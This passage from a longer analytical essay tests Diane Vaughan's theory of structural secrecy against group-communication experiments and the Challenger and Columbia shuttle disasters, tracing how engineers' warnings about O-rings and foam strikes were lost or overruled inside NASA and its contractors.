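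As in Crémer and colleagues' model, these groups lost mostly time, because the newcomers could ask questions until they found the right photographs.

People also failed to foresee the problem, which probably matters more for structural secrecy. Before the merger, Weber and Camerer showed the students every previous time for both pairs and offered a cash prize for accurately predicting the merged group's average. The average prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too optimistic. Afterwards, employees who had moved to a new manager rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and the new one's at 4.8. Managers and their old partners recognized that the newcomer had the harder job, but on average still rated the newcomer as less able. They tended to blame a person for a difficulty that came from the two codes.

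A later experiment qualifies the finding about optimism. In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), participants bid the extra payment they would need to join a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. Participants as a whole estimated the cost of merging fairly accurately, but the lowest bidders were too optimistic. If companies choose mergers in a similar way, the managers who go ahead will tend to be those who most underestimate how hard it will be for the merged groups to understand each other.

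### Passing a risk from person to person

The experiments so far put everyone in direct contact. In a large organization, several people may retell a warning before it reaches the person who makes the decision. Transmission chain experiments, which work like the children's game of telephone, test what happens to the message along the way.

In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical in some soaps and toothpastes. Gaissmaier explains in *How Does Risk Perception Change over the Course of Communication Chains?* that the first person in a chain received a balanced overview of the chemical and its risks, and the information then passed from one person to the next. The content of the message gradually disappeared with retelling, but people's sense of the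 danger spread down the chain and grew as they influenced each other.

The loss of content is what one would expect from the previous section's calculation about caveats. But that calculation can't explain why a risk would look bigger, and if anything, losing caveats makes a conclusion look safer than it is. The person at the end of a triclosan chain would be worried without knowing quite why. NASA's top managers made the opposite error about the boosters, but in both cases the judgment outlasted the reasons for it, as one would expect from uncertainty absorption.

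The triclosan result may not carry over to engineers or civil servants, because the participants were laypeople with no duty to report accurately and no file to send along with the message. The effect can also vary with stress. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020), participants read six articles about triclosan, from sources that included Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association, and then wrote a message about it to another participant. Those under acute stress amplified the risk less.

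### From the laboratory to the organization

In most of these experiments, a few students work together for an hour or two, and none of them has authority over the others. A real department has written records and more time, and its members may know whom to ask, so it could lose less knowledge than the students did.

But the experiments also skip what may be the hardest step for an organization, which is bringing the right people together. Stasser and Titus put the right four students in a room, told them what to decide and gave the group the facts it needed. The hospital's pharmacist, nurses and IT staff had no reason to meet, and nobody knew there was a decision to make. The failure rates in these experiments cover only groups that have already been brought together, so they are not estimates of how much knowledge an organization loses.

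Experimenters also design hidden profiles so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer. When the shared facts point to the right answer, a group loses little by concentrating on them. We cannot learn from these experiments how often decisions at work are hidden profiles.

Some evidence comes from outside the student laboratory. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about medical teams meeting online, cites a study in which clinical teams meeting face to face made significantly more wrong diagnoses when a case contained a hidden profile. It also notes that Lu and colleagues found no disadvantage for groups that communicated by computer, either in sharing unshared facts or in decision quality. Tausczik and Huang tested online discussions with 4 to 32 participants. Larger groups tended to share more facts, but people in medium-sized groups performed best, so sharing more facts did not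 by itself lead to better decisions.

The effect of hierarchy is harder to judge because most of these studies leave it out. A senior person could draw out facts that only one member has, and Lightle and colleagues pass on a suggestion that leaders be trained to do so. A junior person who alone knows something might also find it harder to raise in front of a superior. If that person then kept quiet for fear of the consequences, the loss would be organizational silence, even though the fact was already hard to share because only one person had it.

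## Does structural secrecy explain the Challenger launch?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the accident to a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because of the cold. When Rogers asked four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle program, whether they had known of this advice, all four testified that they had not.

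Vaughan blames such failures on the structure of NASA and its contractors, while the commission put much of the blame on managers who kept problems to themselves. The evidence supports Vaughan's explanation for the loss of several pieces of knowledge before the launch, but supports it less strongly for the last one, Thiokol's advice.

### A seal that had to move

Each booster held its fuel in four steel cases stacked end to end. The rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, ran around the joint. Putty in front of them shielded them from the heat. When the motor lit, the pressure was supposed to push the putty inward, compress the air behind it and force the first O-ring into the gap between the metal parts, sealing it. If that ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the gap.

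Thiokol based the design on the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint, and NASA's selection officials praised Thiokol's addition of a second ring as an innovation. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The two sides of the joint bent apart, widening the gap between them by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), although Thiokol had calculated that the gap would close. The rubber would therefore have to spring outward within a fraction of a second to follow the metal, and the second ring might lose contact altogether.

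Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared a cold O-ring to a brick being shoved into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. Thiokol measured the effect in early 1985. At 100°F, an O-ring kept contact with metal that moved as the joint did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol estimated that the second ring had only a slight chance of holding once a third of a second had passed.

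### How the damage became acceptable

NASA managed the shuttle in four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol were Level IV, the booster managers at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were Level III, the program manager in Houston was Level II, and headquarters was Level I. In the Flight Readiness Review, each level certified its hardware to the level above.

Marshall's own engineers were the first to object to the joint. Leon Ray wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to the memo, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy.

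Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in flight. On the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. Marshall did not enter this in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the Level I review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Marshall told headquarters that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of less than 6%. Headquarters accepted that some erosion might occur, and the next mission flew.

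The engineers had a plausible explanation for the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the O-rings to check for leaks. This blew small holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rubber in a narrow jet. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA kept the high pressure anyway, because at lower pressures the putty alone could hold the air and the test could miss a faulty ring.

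Then erosion on a flight in April 1985 exceeded the supposed maximum. The first O-ring in one nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the gas then damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be addressed before every launch. He waived it for six consecutive flights, reasoning that a stronger leak check would have caught the faulty ring. After the accident, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the joints between the cases too. She had not worked on the boosters, so her suggestion lends some support to Vaughan's view that an outsider with access to the details might have interrupted the pattern.

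### Vaughan's explanation

When Challenger was lost, Vaughan had been preparing a conference paper on secrecy since the previous month, as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. The short project she planned took about nine years. She had access to more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents at the National Archives, along with over 9,000 pages of depositions. She read the documents before she interviewed anyone, because she expected hindsight to distort what people remembered about such a public disaster. Boisjoly and Ray taught her the engineering. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, from 1977 to the launch.

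This method is good at recovering what people believed before they knew the outcome, but less good at detecting concealment, because people who withhold information rarely record that they did.

Vaughan found that the pattern of damage made each new case easy to accept. Most flights had no booster problems, and the damage that did occur seemed random and had a different local cause each time. She argues that the engineers would have had a much stronger signal if every flight had come back with the same damage. Instead, the normalization of deviance happened in small steps.

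The commission had described a similar drift. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the panel, called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return persuaded NASA to lower its standards a little. In Vaughan's account, however, each step was supported by a serious engineering argument, which engineers accepted as readily as managers did.

The testimony of the launch's best-known opponents partly supports Vaughan's account. Boisjoly said his own bench tests had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, asked NASA in December 1985 to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although he noted that a full solution was some way off. Seven weeks later, both men argued against the launch.

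Others had been more alarmed. Boisjoly himself had warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Vaughan argues that the belief that the risk was acceptable persisted partly because of what she calls the culture of production. NASA's engineers had inherited high standards of proof from the Apollo moon program, but by the 1980s they also had to keep to a budget and a schedule and follow many procedures. They worried about the joint, but stopping flights long enough to test it properly would have been expensive. Having followed every procedure also reassured them that their assessment was sound.

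### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling heard that the temperature in Florida would fall far below what it had been for any earlier flight, and he called together Thiokol's engineers in Utah. A first teleconference with Marshall's managers began at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his boss Stanley Reinartz, on the same call, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, but Reinartz decided not to.

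A larger teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., with 14 people at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall and five at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The engineers presented their charts, some handwritten. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The commission later estimated that Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C).

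George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and later conceded that he may have asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA's managers asked him to.

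Thiokol asked for five minutes, muted its line and stayed off the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the black soot behind the seals. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch, although according to Boisjoly no engineer had spoken in favor of it.

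Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, and they had none. When Thiokol came back on the line, its program vice president, Joe Kilminster, read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

### Who did not know what?

NASA's booster managers heard the engineers' original advice directly, so organizational structure did not keep it from them. Other knowledge was lost at other organizational boundaries, that night and earlier. The table lists the main cases from the commission's evidence.

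| What was known | Who knew it | Who did not | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall engineers considered the joint unacceptable (1978–79) | Marshall | Thiokol | Marshall apparently sent Thiokol no copy of the memos |
| Cold might make leaks more likely (February 1985) | Thiokol, Marshall | Headquarters | Marshall reduced an 18-page analysis to one page |
| Marshall had imposed a launch constraint and kept waiving it | Marshall's booster managers | Levels I and II | Marshall did not pass it up |
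| Thiokol first advised against the launch | Everyone on the call | Aldrich and headquarters | Reinartz and Mulloy treated it as a Level III matter |
| Thiokol's engineers still objected after the caucus | Thiokol in Utah | Marshall and Kennedy | Thiokol had muted its line, and nobody in Utah spoke up afterwards |
| Part of the right booster measured about 8°F | The ice inspection crew | The people worried about the seals | The crew had no rule that made it worth reporting |

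The last row comes closest to structural secrecy as Vaughan defines it. On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared thermometer. The left booster was about 25°F, and the right was about 8°F near its lower end, not far from the joint that failed. NASA had no launch rule for surface temperatures, so the crew was not concerned and did not report the readings. The engineers who had argued the night before about the effect of cold on the rubber were in Utah. Like the hospital's pharmacist and nurses, each group had a fact that would have mattered to the other and no reason to get in touch.

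The one-page summary also fits her theory well. Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that low temperature "enhanced probability of blow-by", meaning gas was more likely to get past a seal. The page that reached headquarters two weeks later described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Marshall may have left it out to avoid awkward questions, but a one-page summary of an 18-page source has to omit nearly everything, and Thiokol itself had concluded that the condition was acceptable.

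The muted line is a less clear case of structural secrecy. Vaughan writes that nobody at the other two sites knew the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch. A video link might have shown Boisjoly's face. But McDonald, who was in the room at Kennedy with Mulloy and Reinartz, testified that he argued with Mulloy for a delay during the caucus. After the call, he told both men that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. So they knew that a senior Thiokol manager still had doubts, even if they did not know about the engineers in Utah. Hardy, at Marshall, had heard McDonald make only one remark on the line, just before the caucus, and took it as support for launching.

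Structure does not fully explain the silence afterwards either. Reinartz's question gave everyone on the line a chance to object. Boisjoly explained that he had said all he could and that managers had the right to decide. According to Vaughan, some participants with useful information also stayed quiet because they deferred to authority or thought others knew more.

A separate dispute about ice on the launch pad shows how a warning can weaken even when nobody mutes a phone line. From California, Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division of Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them told the launch meeting in Florida that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich, who chaired the meeting, came away thinking there was a small additional risk that nobody could quantify.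 NASA's director of shuttle engineering said the statement had not sounded like Rockwell's usual way of stopping a launch. The commission found the recommendation ambiguous and also faulted NASA's response to it. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange suggests that Thiokol's objection might have lost some of its force even if it had reached Aldrich.

Some knowledge about the joint did reach headquarters. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail on every case of O-ring damage. They called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" but recommended that flights continue while they worked on a solution. The commission later thought this history was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but headquarters let the shuttle keep flying. Vaughan's idea of information dependence can explain this, since headquarters received the conclusion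 along with the data and had no analysis of its own. If so, giving headquarters more information would not have been enough to stop the flights.

The people this briefing missed were in the middle of the hierarchy. Aldrich testified that headquarters and Marshall held their reviews that summer without going through his office. Marshall had also ordered new booster cases with a modified joint, and Aldrich said he would have realized that something was going on if he had controlled the budget for them. He also found that Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion did not trigger the reports that NASA required for anomalies. When people skip a level of a hierarchy, someone in the middle can know less than both his superiors and his subordinates.

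The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work, also expected less of NASA's reviews than the commission did. In a passage Vaughan quotes from its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the committee wrote that Flight Readiness Reviews "are not intended to replace engineering analysis". It did not think they could stop a flight because of a flaw that the project's managers had already accepted, but the commission believed that a well-managed system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint. The committee's view is closer to Vaughan's because it places the decisive error before the reviews began.

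### The chart nobody drew

After the accident, two investigators for the commission, neither of them an engineer, plotted seal damage against temperature for all the earlier launches, which nobody had done before the launch. On the night of the teleconference, the managers compared only the flights with damage. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the damage showed no clear pattern, so the leak at 75°F seemed to refute Boisjoly.

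The link between cold and seal damage is clearer when the undamaged flights are included. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals in the joints between the cases, compared with three of the 19 inspected launches at 66°F or above. One other launch in the warmer group lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them.

If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 23, the chance that they would include all four cold ones would be 1 in 253. All the cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure on these joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which could have caused the damage instead. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, six of which had damage, the chance is still only 1 in 91. The evidence is a little weaker than these odds suggest, because anyone who draws the line between cold and warm flights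 after seeing the results can put it where the contrast is greatest.

Vaughan believes the chart would have stopped the launch. This is plausible because Hardy had already said he would not go against Thiokol, so the chart would only have had to persuade Thiokol's four managers to stand by their engineers.

Structural secrecy explains only part of why nobody charted temperature against joint damage with the undamaged flights included. Vaughan reports that the Utah engineers were rushing to meet a deadline they had set themselves, so they divided up the charts and faxed them without looking at them together. This spread the analysis over several people, and NASA's managers found errors in it. But the engineers had all the data. They knew the temperatures and that most flights had come back without damage to these joints, but they did not think to combine the two. A group can make that mistake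 even when every member knows all the facts.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The commission was troubled by what it saw as Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission criticized Mulloy especially harshly. After the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz had phoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters and their parachutes, but they did not mention the two-hour argument about whether the boosters' seals would work. Aldrich decided to go ahead with the launch.

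Mulloy argued in his defense that the seals were a Level III issue and that his level had resolved it. The launch would not break any of NASA's launch criteria, so it did not need a waiver, and his office settled many such problems without telling Aldrich. Vaughan checked the violations that the commission alleged against the managers and agreed with Mulloy, concluding that "no rules were violated".

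That is probably too sweeping. According to the commission, NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not report the July 1985 constraint. Aldrich also testified that holding reviews without his office went against the program's documented reporting channels. Vaughan showed that the commission had misread NASA's rules on waivers, so it may have misread this rule too. But her finding about the other alleged violations does not show that Marshall followed this rule.

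Mulloy said the constraint was missing from Challenger's own readiness review because of a clerical error. By his account, Thiokol had asked NASA in December to close the problem, and staff had wrongly marked it as closed, so nobody raised it. Marshall recorded Thiokol's request on 18 December but did not mark the problem "considered closed" until 23 January, eight days after the Level I review. His explanation works only if the December entry was enough to take the problem off the agenda. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had drafted the request, was asked why he wanted to close a problem he was still trying to solve. "Because I was asked to do it," he said. He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list.

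Whether the managers followed the rules does not settle whether they suppressed the engineers' advice. NASA required its managers to report critical problems upward, but it left them to judge what was critical. A manager could decide that a problem was minor because he sincerely believed it or because reporting it would delay his launch, and he would comply with the rule either way. Breaking a rule would not prove concealment either, because people also forget or misunderstand rules. Concealment depends on whether Mulloy and Reinartz deliberately withheld something they knew Aldrich would want.

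There is some evidence that Reinartz, at least, knew this, because Lovingood had advised him to alert Aldrich. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

On the other hand, the two men did not behave as if they were hiding the dispute from everyone. They told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about Thiokol's concern before the teleconference and again at five the next morning. The second time, they said both sides had discussed the problem thoroughly and resolved it, and they showed him Thiokol's signed recommendation. Lucas knew some people at Thiokol had at first opposed a launch below 53°F. He testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all the engineers were against it. Because he was outside the official chain for launch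 decisions, Lucas did not tell Aldrich either.

The loss of the warning between the teleconference and Lucas looks like uncertainty absorption, since the disagreement disappeared and the conclusion remained. The call to Aldrich is harder to explain this way. The hierarchy let Reinartz and Mulloy decide whether to tell him about the seals, but they still had to make that decision, and Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had made it. They may have believed that the matter was closed, in which case they misjudged what Aldrich needed to know but did not conceal anything. Either way, the organization's size and specialized language had little to do with the omission, because both men had the information and had Aldrich on the phone.

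### Culture or power?

Another objection to Vaughan's account is that it attributes to culture what power would explain better. The commission found that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem quickly. A Columbia Magazine article for the accident's fortieth anniversary popularizes Vaughan's theory but still describes Thiokol's managers as overruling their engineers under pressure from NASA.

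The managers gave different accounts of how this pressure affected them. Mason said that Marshall's criticism had not made much difference to him. Lund said he began to wonder what he had missed when Hardy said he was appalled.

Vaughan accounts for power but places most of it further from the launch. Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders had promised a shuttle that would fly often and help pay for itself. That promise put pressure on everyone who worked on the shuttle, and in her view the pressure shaped what engineers and managers considered reasonable before they consciously weighed any costs. She also holds that the leaders who made these bargains intended no harm.

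The idea of a shared culture fits the evidence well for the years up to 1985, because engineers and managers mostly supported the same assessments. It fits the night before the launch less well, because they then divided largely by rank. Vaughan makes this division look smaller by reporting that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the seals but no catastrophe. Even so, the engineers who spoke wanted to wait, and the managers who made the decision chose to launch. A culture that both groups shared cannot explain why the managers prevailed. Thiokol's four managers had the authority to decide, and they used it after the two engineers who objected most strongly had explained the danger to them in person.

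## Did the loss of Columbia confirm the theory?

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning from orbit, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January and hit the left wing at about 500 miles (800 km) per hour, breaching the heat shield. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing and melted its aluminum structure.

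In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that she predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book on Challenger. The official investigation of the Columbia accident adopted much of her explanation, but it was less independent of her than it looks. The accident supports her account of how NASA came to accept a recurring problem. It gives weaker support to structural secrecy, because senior managers knew about the foam strike the day after the launch and then turned down a request for pictures that might have shown the damage.

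### Why foam seemed harmless

NASA's specifications did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had been hitting it for years. In chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) explains that NASA expected launch and re-entry to damage some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted time and money to replace them, so foam damage looked like routine maintenance. In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. Managers had always classed foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly, but this time they chose not to. They set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

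During the same period, NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked metal parts. It had the same departments, contractors and layers of management then, so structure alone cannot explain why it let the foam problem continue. The Board attributed the difference to how engineers and managers saw the risks. Foam lacked the other faults' obvious connection to losing a shuttle. This fits the normalization of deviance better than it fits structural secrecy, although structure may have prolonged the mistake. NASA had no systematic procedure for tracking trends, and took surprisingly long to assemble trend data when the Board asked for it.

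### What happened to the engineers' concern

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the concern about the wing almost hour by hour. The day after the launch, engineers reviewing the film found the foam strike, but none of their cameras showed clearly where the foam had hit. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center to obtain military pictures of the wing in orbit. The engineers also e-mailed a report and video clips to people throughout NASA and its contractors. News of the strike spread almost immediately, unlike the ice crew's temperature readings before the Challenger launch, which never reached the people who needed them.

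That afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, managers agreed that it was not a safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested it only with pieces up to 3 cubic inches, and they estimated the piece that hit Columbia at about 1,200. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from California to Houston. The engineer who ran it in Houston had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but he did not consult his more experienced colleagues in California.

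Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. For the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, they used a similar formula based on ice. It predicted that debris would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the engineers did no further analysis of the panels.

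The engineers, now organized as the Debris Assessment Team, wanted pictures to resolve the question. The table shows how their concern was presented at each stage, from the analysis to the managers' meeting.

| Step | What happened | Structural loss or managerial choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | An inexperienced user ran Crater without consulting the office that knew it best | Structural |
| The team's status | The team did not get the official status that NASA's procedures called for, so it had no clear link to the program's managers | Mostly structural |
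| First request for pictures | Managers cancelled it and apologized to the Defense Department because it had not gone through "proper channels" | Choice |
| The team's own request | Managers asked it to show a "mandatory need" without explaining how | Choice |
| Slides | The demoralized team left out a slide about the need for better pictures | Silence after a refusal |
| Briefing | A manager condensed the team's presentation into an informal talk, and its uncertainties disappeared | Structural |
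| Managers' meeting | The chair asked for further comments, and nobody from the team spoke | Silence before a superior |

The briefing is the clearest case of uncertainty absorption. The team described its Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who was briefed thought it was rigorous. The Board partly blamed the slides, whose headings and large bullet points emphasized what managers already believed. The same manager then summarized the analysis aloud for the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight, which never heard the full list of assumptions.

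The refusals are harder to attribute to structure. The first request bypassed the Mission Management Team, and the second went through the engineering directorate instead of the shuttle program, so neither had much authority behind it. But a manager can approve a sensible request that arrives by the wrong route. The demand for a "mandatory need" was also nearly impossible to meet, because the engineers needed the pictures to prove that need.

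These refusals also show a limit of the theory. If everyone at NASA had pooled what they knew, they would have learned that the damage analysis was shaky and that many engineers were worried, but not that the wing had a hole in it, because nobody knew that. NASA did not have distributed knowledge of the damage, and it lost its best chance of finding out when managers cancelled the request for pictures.

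The most senior people also had some warning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, looked again at the argument that had allowed the shuttle to keep flying after the October foam strike. On 21 January, she e-mailed her boss that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the meeting that accepted the argument, and neither had questioned it. Ham continued to describe foam as a maintenance problem. She could see without an engineer's help that the earlier argument was weak, although she may not have known how weak the new analysis was.

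### Differences from Challenger

Vaughan was more cautious about comparing Columbia to Challenger in April 2003 than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was in August. At the Board's *Public Hearing* (2003), she warned that "what we see now as similarities are yet to be proved". She said there was evidence of production pressure in the Challenger case "that I haven't seen yet in Columbia". She also knew of no engineers who had raised concerns about foam over the years, as Thiokol's engineers had about the seals.

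The Board later looked for such a record and found none. This weakens the case for structural secrecy in the years before the flight, because NASA's hierarchy cannot have blocked warnings that nobody gave. It is consistent with the other difference Vaughan noted at the time, that NASA had accepted tile damage as normal even before the first shuttle flew. By 2003, most of the people closest to the problem shared the belief that foam was harmless.

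The final report covers schedule pressure in much more detail. NASA's leaders had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. By December 2002, the schedule had no slack left. Managers expected to be one or two months late even with a third shift and work over the holidays. Any delay to one flight would now delay the others, and Ham was also responsible for preparing the next one.

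The Board concluded that the managers' concern about the foam strike was mostly for the schedule, not for the shuttle in orbit. In its formal finding, it said only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" their decisions. Chapter 8, which Vaughan drafted, states more firmly that Ham's priority was to avoid delaying the next flight. Vaughan later went further, writing that a field investigator's report had proved that production pressure affected the decisions about the foam strike.

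Judging by the published e-mails, the more careful wording seems right. Ham was thinking about the next launch, but a manager who sincerely believed the foam was harmless would have done that with or without a deadline. The e-mails therefore do not show that she would have approved the pictures with more time.

### How independent was the confirmation?

Vaughan's prediction is weak evidence on its own because it had no date. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 flights would be 63%, however well NASA was managed. The better test is whether the second accident happened in the way her theory would suggest, but most people learned the answer from a report she helped write.

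By her own account, Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, read her book two weeks after the accident and began recommending its ideas to his colleagues. Before the Board had all its members, he already wanted to devote much of the report to social causes. The three chapters on these causes in the early outline matched the three parts of her explanation for Challenger. When she arrived to testify in April, expecting a hostile reception, staff members asked her to sign their copies of her book. She commented on drafts in May and joined the paid staff around the end of June. She drafted chapter 8 and helped work sociological ideas into the other chapters.

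The Board questioned what Vaughan wrote. Gehman at first told her that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", and 13 readers spent four hours going through her chapter line by line. Air Force safety specialists on the staff, who preferred psychological explanations, debated with her for weeks. But she reports that her chapter kept all its original points, and that no competing theory of NASA's part in the accident reached the public.

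She also kept giving interviews that summer without telling reporters that she had joined the staff, an omission she later called deception. Newspaper readers could easily have mistaken her comments for outside support for the Board. They were in the same position as Dan, who heard Bob and Carol agree but could not tell how much of their agreement came from Ann.

The underlying evidence is more independent of Vaughan's theory than the interpretation is. The log entries, e-mails and Crater results date from January 2003, before Gehman had opened the book. They show that managers dismissed the strike before the analysis began, whether or not one accepts the theory. Chapter 6, which sets out these events in order, is therefore better evidence than chapter 8, which compares selected events with Challenger. But even for chapter 6, investigators who already had a theory chose which e-mails to print.

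The theory also fits two very different decisions. Before Challenger, 34 people argued for one evening in a tightly organized teleconference. During Columbia's flight, engineers at several NASA centers had two weeks and formed their own e-mail groups. The Board blamed strict procedure for silencing engineers in both cases, but it also criticized Columbia's managers for meeting irregularly and working too informally. If both too much procedure and too little can cause an organization to lose knowledge, it is hard to think of an accident that would count against the theory. The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance which kind of knowledge each arrangement loses.

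### Reforms before and after Columbia

NASA had tried to fix its communication problems after Challenger. It moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and created a central safety office, but did not give the office the direct authority the presidential commission had recommended. The Board found that managers later undid many of the changes as they cut costs and gave more work to contractors.

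One surviving reform had an unintended effect. NASA had introduced the label "out-of-family" so that problems outside its experience would get more attention. Familiar problems became "in-family" and got less, and foam strikes ended up in this group. NASA and its contractors did label the strike on Columbia "out-of-family" at first, but the engineers still did not get their pictures.

Including safety staff in meetings had not helped much either. Nobody had invited them to the Challenger teleconference. In 2003, they attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings, but according to the Board they "simply listened and concurred". They depended on the program they were supposed to supervise and had no analysis of their own to challenge it with.

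The Board therefore asked for changes in who had power as well as in who received information. It wanted safety staff to have equal and independent representation, and technical experts to be able to get the resources they needed. It criticized managers in both accidents for neither asking each participant for an opinion nor bringing in outsiders. It also recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources. At the April hearing, Vaughan had suggested letting engineers order pictures on their own authority. That would have prevented the two refusals, which better summaries would not have done.

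NASA assigned an internal group, the Diaz Team, to identify which of the Board's findings applied to the whole agency. The team described a "stove-piped hierarchy", in which information moved up and down within units but not easily between them, and people did not fully understand their own responsibilities. It wanted NASA to treat every anomaly as a problem until someone proved otherwise, which would reverse the burden of proof that engineers had been unable to meet in both accidents. The team also called for more formal rules on communication and reporting. These might give a worried engineer a clear way to reach senior managers, but managers had used the existing rules about channels to justify cancelling the first request for pictures.

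Vaughan saw some of NASA's early response firsthand at a retreat for its senior leaders in October 2003, where the heads of the shuttle and space station programs told her that headquarters was the main obstacle to safety and change. They described struggling to convince their superiors, as engineers had before both accidents. One asked whether he should tell his staff that NASA would comply with the Board's recommendations or only "legally comply". Headquarters was imposing changes so quickly, and with so little explanation, that many people were unsure of their responsibilities.

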